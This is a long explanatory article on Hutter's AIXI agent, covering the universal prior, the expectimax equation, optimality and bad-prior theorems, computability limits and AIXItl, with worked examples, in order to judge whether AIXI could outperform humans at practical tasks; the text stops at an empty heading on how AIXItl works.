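# Could AIXI Outperform Humans at Practical Tasks on Physically Possible Computers?

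## What is AIXI, and what would it mean for it to outperform humans?

AIXI is a mathematical definition of an ideal agent, introduced by Marcus Hutter in 2000. The agent starts with almost no knowledge of its surroundings. It treats every computable description of them as a hypothesis, gives simpler descriptions more weight, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. No computer can run AIXI exactly, because it would need unlimited computation. Hutter still considers it a formal solution to the problem of artificial intelligence, and it has led some people to expect that a large enough computer running something close to AIXI would do better than people at the things people do. Whether that is plausible depends on how AIXI works and on what "better" means.

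### Actions, observations and rewards

Hutter took the setting from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a program learns from numerical rewards. In each cycle, an agent sends an action to an environment, which returns an observation and a reward. The history is the record of everything exchanged so far, and a policy is a rule that gives an action for every possible history. The agent aims to collect as much total reward as it can.

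Legg and Hutter (2007) illustrate the loop with a coin game in *Universal Intelligence*. In each cycle, two 50-cent coins are tossed, and before they settle the player guesses whether they will show 0, 1 or 2 heads. The guess is the action, the fallen coins are the observation, and the reward is both coins ($1) for a correct guess and nothing for a wrong one. With fair coins, guessing 1 wins half the time and each of the other guesses wins a quarter of the time, so the best policy is to always guess 1. If the coins are strongly biased, a good player eventually notices and changes its guess.

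The environment includes both the coins and the rule that assigns rewards, so giving an agent a task means specifying an environment. Rewards can be very sparse. In chess, for example, the agent could receive +1 for winning, −1 for losing, and 0 for every move before the game ends.

AIXI is Hutter's answer to how an agent should act when it does not fully know its environment. If the agent did, it could find the best policy by a conceptually easy, though perhaps long, calculation.

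### The universal prior

An agent in an unknown environment needs some way to choose among hypotheses that fit the data equally well. Most people asked to continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 say 10. Legg and Hutter point out that the polynomial 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also passes through those four numbers, and its next value is 58. People prefer 10 because the rule behind it is simpler.

In 1964 Ray Solomonoff made this preference exact. Take a universal Turing machine, which is a machine that can run any program, and feed it a program written by flipping a fair coin for each bit. The universal prior of a string *x* is the probability that the machine's output begins with *x*. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, writes it as

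$$\xi(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p)=x*} 2^{-\ell(p)}$$

where *U* is the machine, the sum runs over the programs *p* whose output starts with *x*, and ℓ(*p*) is the length of *p* in bits. A particular 10-bit program comes up with probability 1 in 1,024, and a 20-bit program with probability of about 1 in a million. Each extra bit halves the weight. A string of a trillion zeros gets a high prior, since a short loop prints it, while a typical random string of the same length has no description much shorter than itself.

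Learning then consists of eliminating every program that fails to predict a new observation, while the remaining programs keep their relative weights. Solomonoff proved that this works very well for prediction. If a computable process generates a sequence of bits, the squared differences between the predictor's probabilities and the true ones have a finite expected sum, even over an infinite sequence. Up to a constant, that sum is at most ½ ln 2 times the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the process, or about 347 for a 1,000-bit program. The theorem concerns how much data the predictor needs. It doesn't limit the computation required, which is where the difficulty will lie.

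### The AIXI equation

AIXI joins this prior to planning. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, gives the whole agent in one line. In cycle *k* it takes the action

$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{o_k r_k} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{o_m r_m} \big[r_k + \cdots + r_m\big] \sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1..a_m)=o_1r_1..o_mr_m} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The letters *a*, *o* and *r* stand for actions, observations and rewards. The formula is easiest to read from the right.

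The last sum is over programs *q*, each of which is a candidate environment that takes the agent's actions as input and outputs observations and rewards. For any imagined future, the sum includes only the programs that would have produced the actual past and would go on to produce that future. Each program is weighted by 2 to the power of minus its length, and the total is the prior weight of that whole course of events. The programs are deterministic, but this doesn't exclude any computable environment, since a noisy environment is equivalent to a mixture of deterministic ones.

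The square brackets contain the rewards the agent would collect from the present cycle *k* to the final cycle *m*. Past rewards do not appear, because no action can change them.

The alternating maxima and sums to the left are called expectimax. Each sum over *o* and *r* averages over what the environment might send back, and each maximum over *a* picks the best action. They alternate because the agent sees each observation before choosing its next action, so its plan can branch. The "arg max" at the far left returns the first action of the best branching plan. The agent performs that action, receives a reply, and repeats the calculation with a history one cycle longer.

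The number *m* sets the horizon, which is how many cycles ahead the agent plans. It can be a fixed lifetime or a window that moves forward with the agent. Many reinforcement learners use discounting instead, which shrinks each reward by a constant factor for every cycle of delay. Legg and Hutter observe that a factor of 0.95 amounts to looking about 20 cycles ahead. A horizon of 5 is enough for tic-tac-toe but too short for chess, and every finite horizon is too short for some task.

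*A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) defines AIXI more briefly, as the optimal policy in a "mixture environment" formed by averaging all the candidate environments using their prior weights.

### A choice worked out by hand

A very small case shows the parts working together. A box has two buttons, left and right, and a lamp that is either dark or lit after each press. Suppose that only three programs could describe the box. (Their lengths are absurdly short, but only the ratios between the weights matter.)

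| Program | Length | Weight | Pressing left | Pressing right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dead box | 1 bit | 1/2 | dark, reward 0 | dark, reward 0 |
| Left only | 2 bits | 1/4 | dark, reward 0.4 | dark, reward 0 |
| Both pay | 3 bits | 1/8 | dark, reward 0.4 | lit, reward 1 |

The agent has already pressed left once and received 0.4. That rules out "Dead box", even though it was the simplest hypothesis. "Left only" and "Both pay" remain, at odds of two to one, and the agent has two more presses.

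If the agent presses left first, both programs predict a dark lamp and a reward of 0.4, so the press is worth (1/4 + 1/8) × 0.4 = 0.15 and the agent learns nothing from it. For the final press, left is again worth 0.15 and right is worth 1/8 × 1 = 0.125. The agent therefore chooses left again, for a total value of 0.30.

If the agent presses right first and the lamp stays dark (weight 1/4), it earns nothing and knows that "Left only" is true. Its best final press is then left, worth 1/4 × 0.4 = 0.10. If the lamp lights (weight 1/8), the agent earns 0.125 immediately and knows that "Both pay" is true, so its best final press is right again, worth another 0.125. The total for starting with right is 0.10 + 0.125 + 0.125 = 0.35.

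AIXI presses right. Dividing both totals by the remaining weight of 3/8 gives the expected rewards, 0.93 for pressing right and 0.80 for the other action. Hutter's formula omits this division because it cannot change which action scores higher.

With only one press left, the agent would choose left, 0.15 against 0.125. A longer horizon makes the gamble worthwhile because the agent can use what it learns. The alternation matters too: an agent that had to fix both presses in advance could not respond to the lamp, and would do best with left twice, for 0.30. If "Both pay" were a single bit longer, its weight would fall to 1/16 and left would win, 0.25 against 0.225. The agent explores even though the formula has no term for curiosity. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report whose authors include Hutter and Legg, describes the same effect in general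 terms: AIXI explores when the information is likely to raise later reward, and stops once it is sufficiently certain.

The real calculation differs from this one in two ways. First, the list of programs is infinite, and no general procedure can determine which of them will ever produce the required output, so a computer can approach AIXI's choice but cannot certify that it has reached it. Second, there are far more possible futures. Two buttons and two lamp states, with the rewards fixed by the program, give 16 action-and-observation paths over two cycles. Hutter had in mind an agent with video input that exchanges around 2¹⁶ bits per cycle, runs for perhaps 2³² cycles, and faces 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ possible combinations of action and perception in each cycle. Such an agent almost never encounters the same situation twice, so it has to generalise to know anything about a new one.

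### Why AIXI has the highest intelligence score

Legg and Hutter also proposed a way to rank agents. Their informal definition is that intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and the formal version, now usually called the Legg-Hutter score, is

$$\Upsilon(\pi) := \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

Here π is the agent's policy and *E* is the set of all computable environments whose total reward never exceeds 1. *V* is the policy's expected total reward in environment μ, and *K*(μ), the Kolmogorov complexity, is the length of the shortest program that describes μ. An agent scores well by earning reward in many environments, and simpler environments count more. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue scores very low on this measure, because chess is one environment with a small weight and Deep Blue can do nothing in the others. A basic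 learner that only keeps a table of which actions have earned reward would score higher.

AIXI has the highest possible score by definition. The score is an agent's expected reward averaged over all computable environments, with simpler environments given more weight, and AIXI is defined as the agent that maximises that average. Legg and Hutter acknowledge that they derived the score from an earlier ranking of agents, which Hutter had built to mirror the AIXI equations. This is reasonable, since a scoring rule should agree with the definition of optimal behaviour, but it means that AIXI's top score is not independent evidence of what it would achieve in an office or a factory.

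According to *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019), almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, but the weighting makes an agent's score depend almost entirely on the rest. An environment above 100 bits contributes less than 10⁻³⁰ to the total. Any environment that contains customers, colleagues or a cluttered workbench is presumably far more complex than that, so two agents could have nearly identical scores and differ greatly in usefulness. The ranking also depends on the choice of universal Turing machine. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) show that under some choices AIXI itself scores close to the minimum.

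No one knows how humans would score. Legg and Hutter expect people to do well in extremely simple environments, but they note that much of the brain is specialised for the human senses, and they leave open whether a person would rank far above some machine learning algorithms. Measuring a person's score would not be simple, because the score is computable only in the limit and any practical test has to approximate it (Legg and Veness, 2011, *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*).

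### Three different claims

"AIXI would outperform humans" can mean at least three things, and an argument for one of them may do nothing for the others.

The boldest theoretical claim is that the uncomputable ideal would outperform humans. Hutter holds that AIXI could learn any learnable task, and probably better than any other unbiased agent. In his 2003 paper, he gives arguments for a corresponding claim, which he expects to hold but does not present as a theorem. "Unbiased" here means free of built-in assumptions about the environment. Humans are not unbiased in this sense, because evolution has fitted their bodies and brains to this planet from birth. "Better" means learning in fewer cycles of interaction, however much computation each cycle takes.

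A second claim is about AIXItl, Hutter's computable version, which considers only programs of at most *l* bits that run for at most *t* steps per cycle. Hutter argues that it is effectively more intelligent than any other agent within the same limits, with a computing time on the order of *t* · 2*ˡ*. Concluding that AIXItl could outperform humans requires two further premises. The first is that a program within some such limits could match a competent person, and the second is that a physically possible computer could run AIXItl with those limits.

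The third claim, that a practical approximation of AIXI would outperform people, is the one that matters to an engineer. People disagreed about it early on. In a mailing-list exchange that Hutter keeps on his website as *AGI Mail-archiv (excerpt on AIXI)*, one participant estimated that the exponential computing requirements would in practice be small enough for at least human-level intelligence on silicon. Another thought the overhead of trying every program made AIXItl a poor way to build anything. Neither gave a calculation to support his view. Genewein and colleagues, writing more than two decades after Hutter's first paper, say that brute-force versions would need very rapidly growing computing power for only linear gains in intelligence.

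This last claim becomes too easy to support if "approximation" is defined too broadly. Genewein and colleagues suggest that training a large neural network to predict internet text can count as a resource-bounded approximation of universal prediction. If so, the success of such a network would be some evidence about AIXI as an ideal, but little evidence about whether a search through programs, followed by expectimax, can be made to work. That combination is what distinguishes AIXI from other ways of building an agent.

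### What counts as a practical task, and as a fair contest

Hutter remarks that unlimited computation would make optimal chess trivial, but not driving a car or surviving in nature, because those problems are hard even to state precisely. Most practical tasks are also hard to specify.

Writing a message has few cycles and a difficult reward. The actions are characters or words, the observation is the reply, and the reward depends on whether the reader understood, agreed or took offence. Almost all the relevant knowledge is about language and people, and the task itself supplies hardly any of it. Controlling a robot arm, by contrast, provides plenty of feedback and involves regular physics, but the controller must respond many times a second, and even a correct command fails if it comes late. Running a business involves a horizon of years, sparse rewards and many other agents who respond to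 what the firm does.

For each of these, outperforming humans has to mean getting a higher expected result over many attempts. Legg and Hutter describe a game in which a stranger offers a player one $10 note after another, and the player gets each one by answering "yes". Unknown to the player, answering "yes" in the thirteenth round means being shot. A dim player who had missed the pattern might answer "no" and live. Genewein and colleagues make the same point about AIXI, which is optimal on average across environments but does not get the highest reward in every one.

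A fair comparison must also account for what each side knows at the start. AIXI is a learning algorithm, so Genewein and colleagues argue that it should be compared with another learning algorithm. Before it is compared with a trained system, it should be conditioned on the same training data. For a human professional, the equivalent of that data is decades of experience and arguably evolutionary history. Hutter imagines a humanoid robot with AIXI for a brain and concedes that it would have to learn vision, language and movement from scratch, and that without a teacher it would run out of battery. Comparing an untaught AIXI with an adult is therefore unfair, and a reasonable test would give AIXI a large record of human life as part of its history, then set both the same new task. Even with equal data, a specialist may win. Genewein and colleagues accept that a more specialised algorithm can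 do better than AIXI on a particular set of benchmarks, and expect AIXI to overtake it only as the set of tasks broadens.

Comparing AIXI with humans requires measuring time in both interaction cycles and seconds. The result can depend on how many cycles are counted. In an example from Legg and Hutter, one agent quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 per cycle, while another spends 80 cycles exploring at an average of 0.2 and then earns 1.0 per cycle. After 100 cycles the first leads by 90 to 36, and the explorer does not catch up until cycle 640. AIXI's definition doesn't account for seconds, because it assumes that the environment waits while the agent computes. Practical tasks such as catching a falling glass or serving an impatient customer have time limits, so a physical machine and a human must act by the same deadline.

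AIXI and a human cannot compete on identical hardware, because a brain cannot run AIXI, but they can use the same sensors and limbs. Both should see the same camera image and move the same arm. AIXI should be allowed any computer that physics permits, because if it loses with that advantage, it would also lose on any realistic computer. The only requirement is that the computer include everything the agent uses, so that AIXI cannot rely on an outside oracle.

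The comparison also needs a fixed human baseline. Genewein and colleagues note that people grow more capable as their technology improves, so human performance keeps changing; in the extreme case, people could match a superintelligence at any task by first building one. For everyday tasks, a sensible baseline is one competent practitioner with the ordinary tools of the trade, such as a fluent writer with a keyboard, a trained operator at the arm's controls, or a manager with staff and accounts.

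## Do AIXI's optimality theorems imply that it beats humans?

AIXI's optimality theorems do not imply that it beats humans. If AIXI had unlimited computation and could evaluate its formula exactly at every step, the theorems would guarantee excellent prediction and the highest expected reward under the universal prior. Neither guarantee means that AIXI would do as well as a competent person in the real world, and later theorems show that some versions of AIXI do almost as badly as possible.

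### What the prediction bound guarantees

The firmest result covers only prediction. Solomonoff's bound limits the expected sum of his predictor's squared errors to ½ ln 2 · *K*(μ), up to an additive constant, where μ is the process that generates the bits. If the shortest program for μ is 1,000 bits long, the limit is about 347, ignoring the constant. A forecast that gets the probability wrong by 0.5 adds 0.25 to the sum, so the predictor can make at most about 1,400 errors of that size on average, however long the sequence runs.

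The result that comes closest to a victory over humans is a companion bound in Hutter's 2003 paper, which covers decisions based on the forecasts. Suppose each decision carries a loss between 0 and 1, and a forecaster who knows μ has a total loss of *L*. Solomonoff's predictor then loses at most 2 ln 2 · *K*(μ) + 2√(*L* ln 2 · *K*(μ)) more. If *K*(μ) is 1,000 bits and *L* is a million, the excess is at most about 54,000, or 5%. Nobody can expect to beat a forecaster who knows the true probabilities, so no person can expect to beat Solomonoff's predictor by more than that margin.

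The margin is narrow only when *K*(μ) is small compared with the number of forecasts. If the shortest description of the process took up a gigabyte, the first term alone would allow 11 billion errors, so the bound would guarantee nothing over a human lifetime of forecasting. The result also requires that the forecasts have no effect on what happens next, which may be true of predicting the weather but not of running a shop.

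### Why the bound does not carry over to action

Hutter pointed out that no comparable bound can hold for any agent whose actions affect the outcome. In one of his examples, which works like a combination lock, only one of a very large number of possible actions earns a reward. With a million equally complex codes, each about 20 bits long, any agent may need nearly a million attempts. A bound like the one for prediction would allow about 28, because a predictor learns the right answer from each wrong guess about the next bit, while an agent that tries a wrong code rules out only that code.

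The difficulty affects AIXI even when its only task is prediction. For an AIXI that looks one cycle ahead and guesses the bits of a computable sequence, Hutter could prove only that the number of errors is at most of order 2ᴷ, where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that generates the sequence. If K is 1,000, that bound is about 10³⁰¹ errors, compared with a bound of about 1,400 for Solomonoff's predictor. Hutter strongly suspected that the true number was far smaller, but admitted that his arguments were weak.

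In his other example, the agent's first action is an irreversible choice between two buttons. One gives a reward of 1 in every later cycle and the other gives none. The two possible worlds differ only in which button is the good one, so any agent that doesn't know which world it is in will get no reward in one of them. Hutter thought it unfair to blame an agent heavily for one uninformed mistake, and proposed counting wrong decisions instead of lost reward. He expected AIXI's share of wrong decisions to shrink to zero in every relevant problem, though he allowed there might be strange exceptions.

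AIXI's predictions about the results of its own behaviour converge to the truth, but its predictions about what other behaviour would have brought may not. Similarly, a shopkeeper who never changes a price can learn exactly how much sells at that price and still have no idea how much would sell at another.

Some accounts of the theory overlook this limit. *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025) says the theory shows that AIXI eventually behaves optimally in any environment to which the prior gives a nonzero probability. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) more accurately says that people conjectured AIXI would converge to optimal behaviour in every computable environment, but that the conjecture is false in general because a bad prior can prevent convergence.

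### Best on average, and beaten by no one everywhere

AIXI provably has the highest expected reward under its own prior and is Pareto optimal, which means that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and strictly better in at least one.

The box with two buttons and a lamp shows that neither result guarantees AIXI will win in a particular world. After one press of the left button, AIXI chose the right button because it had the higher expected total. If only the left button pays, AIXI earns nothing on the first of its next two presses and 0.4 on the second, while someone who presses left both times earns 0.8. If both buttons pay, AIXI earns 2 and the other player still earns 0.8. AIXI therefore does better on average but earns half as much as the other player in one of the two possible worlds. Hutter noted that any policy based on a better estimate of the true environment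 than AIXI's will beat AIXI there, and will probably do worse elsewhere. A human professional plausibly follows such a policy.

The stubborn player is Pareto optimal too, since AIXI does worse than that player in one of the worlds. Leike and Hutter proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that every policy, even one of doing nothing, is Pareto optimal when the class contains all computable environments. If a rival supposedly improves on a policy, the two must choose different actions at some point in some history. The class contains an environment that reproduces that history, then gives a reward of 1 forever to an agent that takes the first policy's action and 0 forever to any other. The rival does worse in that environment, so it isn't an improvement everywhere.

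In *On the Foundations of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Catt (2022) therefore lists Pareto optimality among the notions too weak to be useful. That leaves the highest expected reward, which Genewein and colleagues treat as the precise sense in which AIXI is optimal.

### "Humans are computable, so AIXI does at least as well"

One argument connects AIXI's optimality to human performance by assuming that human behaviour comes from physical processes and that a computer could in principle simulate them. Genewein and colleagues call the second assumption widely accepted, though not undisputed. AIXI chooses the best of all policies, including every computable one. If both assumptions hold, a skilled person's policy is among the options, and AIXI would reject it only for a better one.

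The last step fails because "better" means better according to AIXI's own estimate. AIXI never estimates that it will do worse than the person would, but its estimate can be wrong. The estimate is an average over environments, and no theorem shows that AIXI does at least as well as every computable policy in each of them.

A short calculation shows how much the expectation is worth. Scale future reward to lie between 0 and 1, and let *w* be the share of belief that AIXI currently gives to the true environment. AIXI's average is at least as high as the person's. In the worst case for the true environment, AIXI would earn the full reward in all the others and the person would earn nothing there. The amount by which AIXI can fall short of the person in the true environment is therefore at most

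$$\frac{1-w}{w}$$

If *w* is 0.99, the shortfall is at most about 0.01, so AIXI comes close to matching any person, or beats them. If *w* is one half or less, the limit is 1 or more and gives no guarantee. At the start, an environment with a complexity above 100 bits has a weight below roughly 10⁻³⁰. The argument from computability therefore works only after AIXI has learned enough to identify its world, including the parts its actions have not yet tested.

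A different kind of theorem would support the inference directly. In "prediction with expert advice", a method from the late 1980s and early 1990s, the predictor makes no assumptions about the environment and competes with a fixed set of experts. If a person were one of the experts, the predictor would do nearly as well as that person. Hutter considered extending the method to agents that act, but believed this was impossible. The irreversible choice of buttons suggests why, because an agent that follows one expert's fatal advice cannot then switch to another expert.

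The outlook is better when the agent can recover from its mistakes. Hutter proved that if a single policy eventually does well in every environment of a class, an agent that averages over that class will too. Repeated games meet this condition, as do many simple tasks in which the agent can always return to any earlier situation. The class of all computable environments doesn't meet it, because it contains both versions of the fatal button, so the theorem doesn't apply to AIXI. Most practical work lies somewhere in between, since some mistakes, like a bad draft, can be fixed and others, like bankrupting a firm, can't be undone.

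### How a bad prior keeps AIXI from learning

The universal prior depends on the choice of universal Turing machine, which acts as the programming language in which AIXI measures simplicity. For prediction, changing the machine has a limited effect, because a compiler can translate programs from one machine to another, so the change adds at most the compiler's length to *K*(μ). A 10,000-bit compiler would raise the bound on total squared error by about 3,500. The compiler's length is fixed for a given pair of machines, but it has no upper limit across all pairs. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) describes the error bounds as finite but arbitrarily large on any particular sequence.

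In 2003 Hutter thought that AIXI, too, depended only slightly on the machine. Leike and Hutter later proved that it can depend heavily on the machine. Their main construction, the "dogmatic prior", starts with any computable policy, such as always pressing left. It then defines an environment, the dogma, that behaves exactly as an ordinary universal prior would predict for as long as the agent presses left. Once the agent does anything else, its reward is 0 forever.

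They then choose a universal machine whose prior gives a weight of 1/2 to the dogma and ε/2 to the ordinary mixture of environments, where ε is a small number. This prior is still universal because every computable environment keeps some weight. If ε is 0.01, the dogma starts out 100 times as probable as the ordinary mixture. Pressing right is then worth nothing if the dogma is true and at most 1 if it is false, so its expected value is less than 0.01. AIXI presses left as long as it expects more than 0.01 from doing so.

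The dogma and the ordinary mixture predict the reply to each left-button press equally well, so the odds stay at 100 to 1 even after a million presses. Only a press of the right button could refute the dogma, but the dogma makes the expected reward from that press too low for the agent to try it. In the box with the lamp, such an AIXI would collect 0.4 per press indefinitely and never see the lamp light up. The agent correctly maximises expected reward, but its prior makes all the useful experiments look disastrous.

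For any computable policy, the same construction gives a universal machine on which AIXI's reward is within ε of that policy's in every environment. If the policy is terrible, AIXI's Legg-Hutter score on an ordinary machine is close to the minimum. AIXI still has the top score on its own machine, but a policy of doing nothing also comes within ε of the top score on a suitable machine. In a task that rewards each correctly predicted bit, a dogmatic AIXI can stick to a policy that gets only a third of them right, which is worse than tossing a coin. A horizon of one cycle would fix this in that task, because AIXI would then ignore any later penalty for deviating from the policy.

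### The danger of exploring enough

Making the agent explore more than it would if it only maximized expected reward can restore a strong guarantee. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every computable environment, the gap between its future reward and the best achievable from its current position shrinks to zero with probability 1. No deterministic agent can have this property. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) introduced an agent called Inq that has it by exploring at random, and more often when it expects to learn more. The proof requires a bounded horizon.

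Optimality "from its current position" has a serious weakness as a standard. An agent that has fallen into an inescapable trap still meets it, because nothing the agent could do would help.

*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) considers a strongly asymptotically optimal agent in a setting where no course of action secures almost the maximum reward forever. It shows that, with probability 1, every definable event, including the agent's own destruction, either happens to the agent or becomes permanently inaccessible to it.

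The reason is that an agent with this guarantee can never stop experimenting. However many times an action has failed, there is some computable environment in which it still leads to a large reward, so the agent must keep trying everything. If an experiment has a 1% chance of destroying the agent each time, the agent has less than a 1% chance of surviving 500 repetitions. It avoids destruction only if it loses every recognisable opportunity to destroy itself. The paper calls this incapacitation, and compares it to a mental hospital that takes away pens. An agent in the real world that had no way to harm itself could do very little.

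AIXI isn't asymptotically optimal, so the theorem doesn't imply that it will destroy itself. AIXI explores only when it expects the information to increase its total reward, so it avoids experiments that it believes are deadly. But how well it recognizes real dangers depends on its prior. A person in an unfamiliar factory also has to choose between staying ignorant and risking harm, and usually resolves this by asking someone who works there.

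Cohen and colleagues built an agent, Mentee, on that principle. It leaves exploration to a mentor, and is more likely to hand over control when it expects to learn more. In the limit, it performs at least as well as the mentor, and its probability of handing over control goes to zero. Catt describes tests in a ten-by-ten grid containing traps, where Mentee outperformed both its weak mentor and asymptotically optimal agents, which often fell into the traps. If the mentor is human, the limit result is very nearly the guarantee that the argument from computability was meant to establish. But it applies to Mentee, not AIXI, and requires a person who is willing to take over.

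### Would a natural machine and human data be enough?

Defenders of AIXI can reply that nobody would use a machine designed to make AIXI fail. Leike and Hutter agree that the machines in their proofs should count as unnatural. One of these machines, which makes AIXI indifferent among all actions for a lifetime of *m* cycles, has no programs of *m* bits or fewer. For a lifetime of a million cycles, even its shortest program would be over a million bits long, which makes the machine easy to recognize as unnatural.

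The dogmatic machine is harder to exclude. With ε at 0.01, programs for the ordinary machine need only about 7 extra bits to run on the dogmatic one. If the favoured policy is simple, the compiler in the other direction is also short. A rule that accepts only machines with short compilers between them could therefore accept the dogmatic machine, and it would still leave open which machine to start from. Markus Müller tried to define natural machines by how easily they simulate one another, but found that the required probability distribution does not exist. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* offers a partial answer by requiring that a suitable class of machines not be able to give arbitrary weights to particular hypotheses.

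The reply is still strong. In any everyday programming language, adding a clause that punishes the first press of the right button makes a program longer and so less probable. A dogma gets 100 times the weight of everything else only if someone deliberately gives it that weight. But nobody has proved that AIXI on an ordinary machine avoids milder versions of the problem, and Leike and Hutter conclude that no optimality result for AIXI is both nontrivial and independent of the machine.

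The second reply is to supply a long record of human life before AIXI acts. Hutter argued that if early observations contain enough information about the environment, in any form, little remains to be learned, and even a very loose bound becomes useful. If the code to the lock appears somewhere in the record, AIXI needs one attempt instead of a million. Data can also overcome a large initial bias. If an awkward machine makes the true description of the world 10,000 bits longer than a false one, the true description starts with a weight 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ times smaller. The weights become equal once the record contains 10,000 bits of evidence for the true description, about as much as a page of text could hold. The record would also describe many traps, because other people have already fallen into them. Genewein and colleagues accept that the choice of machine may matter in practice, and they suggest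 a similar remedy, which is to collect as much data from interesting sources as possible and train an approximate universal predictor on it.

How well this works depends on whose actions are in the record. A dogma about what will happen when AIXI itself presses the right button is consistent with any number of films of other people pressing it. Genewein and colleagues note that observing others can be insufficient for learning cause and effect in decision tasks. A firm's files might show that customers who receive refunds seldom return, but not whether the refunds drove them away or they were already leaving. A better method is for a person to operate AIXI's controls for a while, so that the record contains AIXI's own actions and their results. If the operator pressed the right button and nothing terrible followed, the original dogma would be false. A dogma that begins only after the operator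 leaves would survive, because no past observation could test it. Human data corrects ignorance about the world, but AIXI is protected from this kind of dogma only if its universal machine is reasonable and gives the dogma little weight.

With both remedies in place, AIXI with unlimited computation would plausibly outperform people at most tasks, because it would have the same information and make far better use of it. That judgement depends on how well the prior suits the actual world, which the theorems don't establish. Genewein and colleagues acknowledge the objection that average performance over all computable worlds may be the wrong measure for a system meant to be useful in this one. Restricting the measure to tasks of human interest would answer the objection, but they warn that a hard restriction would invalidate many of AIXI's optimality guarantees.

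## What version of AIXI can run on a finite computer?

A finite computer cannot run AIXI, but it can run AIXItl, Hutter's computable version. AIXItl has a fixed running time per step, which doubles with every extra bit of program length it allows. It is proved to do at least as well as any program within its length and time limits that provably never overestimates its expected reward. That condition is very demanding. A computer can also approximate AIXI directly and improve its answer for as long as it runs, but nobody can know when the answer is good enough.

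### Why no program computes AIXI

*Computable Variants of AIXI which are More Powerful than AIXItl* (Katayama, 2018) lists three obstacles to computing AIXI. A program that represents a candidate environment may run forever without producing output, AIXI must sum over infinitely many candidates, and the sums are real numbers with infinitely many digits. The first obstacle is the worst because no general procedure can tell whether a program will ever stop (the halting problem).

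Leike and Hutter (2017), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI*, proved that no program can compute AIXI's action for every history, whichever universal Turing machine AIXI uses. Suppose such a program existed. Someone could then write an environment that runs it, gives a reward of 0 for as long as the agent does what the program would do, and gives a reward of 1 in every later cycle once the agent does anything else.

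AIXI always follows its own policy, so it would earn 0 forever in this environment. It would also learn to expect 0, because its predictions about its own behaviour converge to the truth. But this environment is computable and is consistent with every reward so far, so it keeps at least its original weight, say 2⁻⁵⁰. Departing from the policy earns the full reward there, so AIXI expects at least 2⁻⁵⁰ from departing. Once it expects less than that from its usual action, it has to depart, which contradicts the assumption that the program computes what AIXI does.

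### A machine that keeps improving its answer

Some uncomputable quantities are limit computable, meaning that a program can output a series of answers that converge to the correct one. Leike and Hutter compare such a program to an anytime algorithm, which a user can stop at any moment to get a preliminary answer. They consider limit computability the minimum requirement for a theoretical ideal, since an ideal that no ordinary computer can approach would be useless in practice.

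A machine could approach AIXI by running programs that model candidate environments in turn, giving each a few more steps in every round and gradually adding longer programs. Whenever a program reproduced the history and predicted a future, the machine would add the program's weight to the total for that future, so the totals could only rise.

In the example of the box with two buttons and a lamp, suppose that "Both pay" is a slow program that needs a billion steps to output anything. Until then, only "Left only" contributes to the totals, and the machine values starting with left at 0.20 and starting with right at 0.10. After the billionth step, the totals become 0.30 and 0.35, so the machine switches to right. Its earlier results would have given no sign of this change, and another slow program could reverse it.

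Hutter wrote in 2003 that an algorithm of this kind eventually settles on AIXI's exact action, which is true when one action is strictly better than the others. If two actions have exactly the same value, their provisional totals can keep overtaking each other forever, and no finite amount of computing can establish that the actions are tied. Leike and Hutter (2015) report in *On the Computability of AIXI* that this is one reason AIXI is not limit computable by default.

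The other reason is that the original formula for an infinite horizon counts only rewards in futures that last forever. This is a flaw because some programs stop producing output, which amounts to the world ending. Suppose one button gives a reward of 1 and then the world ends, while the other gives a reward of 0.01 and the world continues without further reward. An agent using the formula would choose the second button. Leike and Hutter corrected this by counting every reward received.

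For the original formula, they built a universal machine on which even some nearly optimal versions of AIXI are not limit computable. For the corrected formula, they showed that exactly optimal behaviour is not limit computable in a specially built environment, which leaves open whether AIXI itself is limit computable.

With the corrected formula, a version of AIXI that always comes within ε of the highest expected reward is limit computable for any ε above zero, and ε can shrink over time. The machine estimates each action's value to within ε/2 and picks the action with the highest estimate. For practical purposes, this removes the problem of ties, because the machine never has to determine whether two values are exactly equal.

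On a universal machine constructed by Leike and Hutter, no program can calculate in advance how long a near-optimal agent must run before it settles on an action. The agent sometimes receives a signal that stands for a particular computation, and then chooses between two buttons. The first gives a reward of 1/2 forever. The second gives a reward of 1 forever if the computation eventually stops, and otherwise the world ends. An agent within 1/9 of optimal must press the second button if and only if the computation eventually stops, so its choices would solve the halting problem. No program can do that, but one that could calculate the agent's running time would only have to run the agent for that long and read off its choice. Whether the same limit holds on every universal machine is an open question.

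The difficulty comes from not knowing the environment. For a known, computable environment that never ends, a program can find a policy within ε of optimal in finite time if the discounting is also computable. *On the Computability of AIXI* acknowledges that for any fixed lifetime, some program must contain a table of the best actions, since only finitely many policies differ. However, no program can produce the right table for every lifetime. Hutter considered direct approximation too slow to be practical.

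### Hutter's first attempt

The obvious way to make AIXI finite is to keep its formula but include only environment programs of at most *l* bits that run for at most *t* steps. Katayama describes AIXItl in roughly these terms, but Hutter considered such an agent and rejected it in favour of a different design.

Its running time is of order *t* · 2*ˡ* multiplied by the number of possible futures. With two buttons, two lamp states and a horizon of 20 cycles, there are 4²⁰ futures, or about a trillion. Hutter's main objection was that the agent would be worth little even if the factor 2*ˡ* did not matter, because it would be superior only to other agents that plan by brute force. A chess player that searches by brute force in a reasonable time plays very poorly.

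### How AIXItl works

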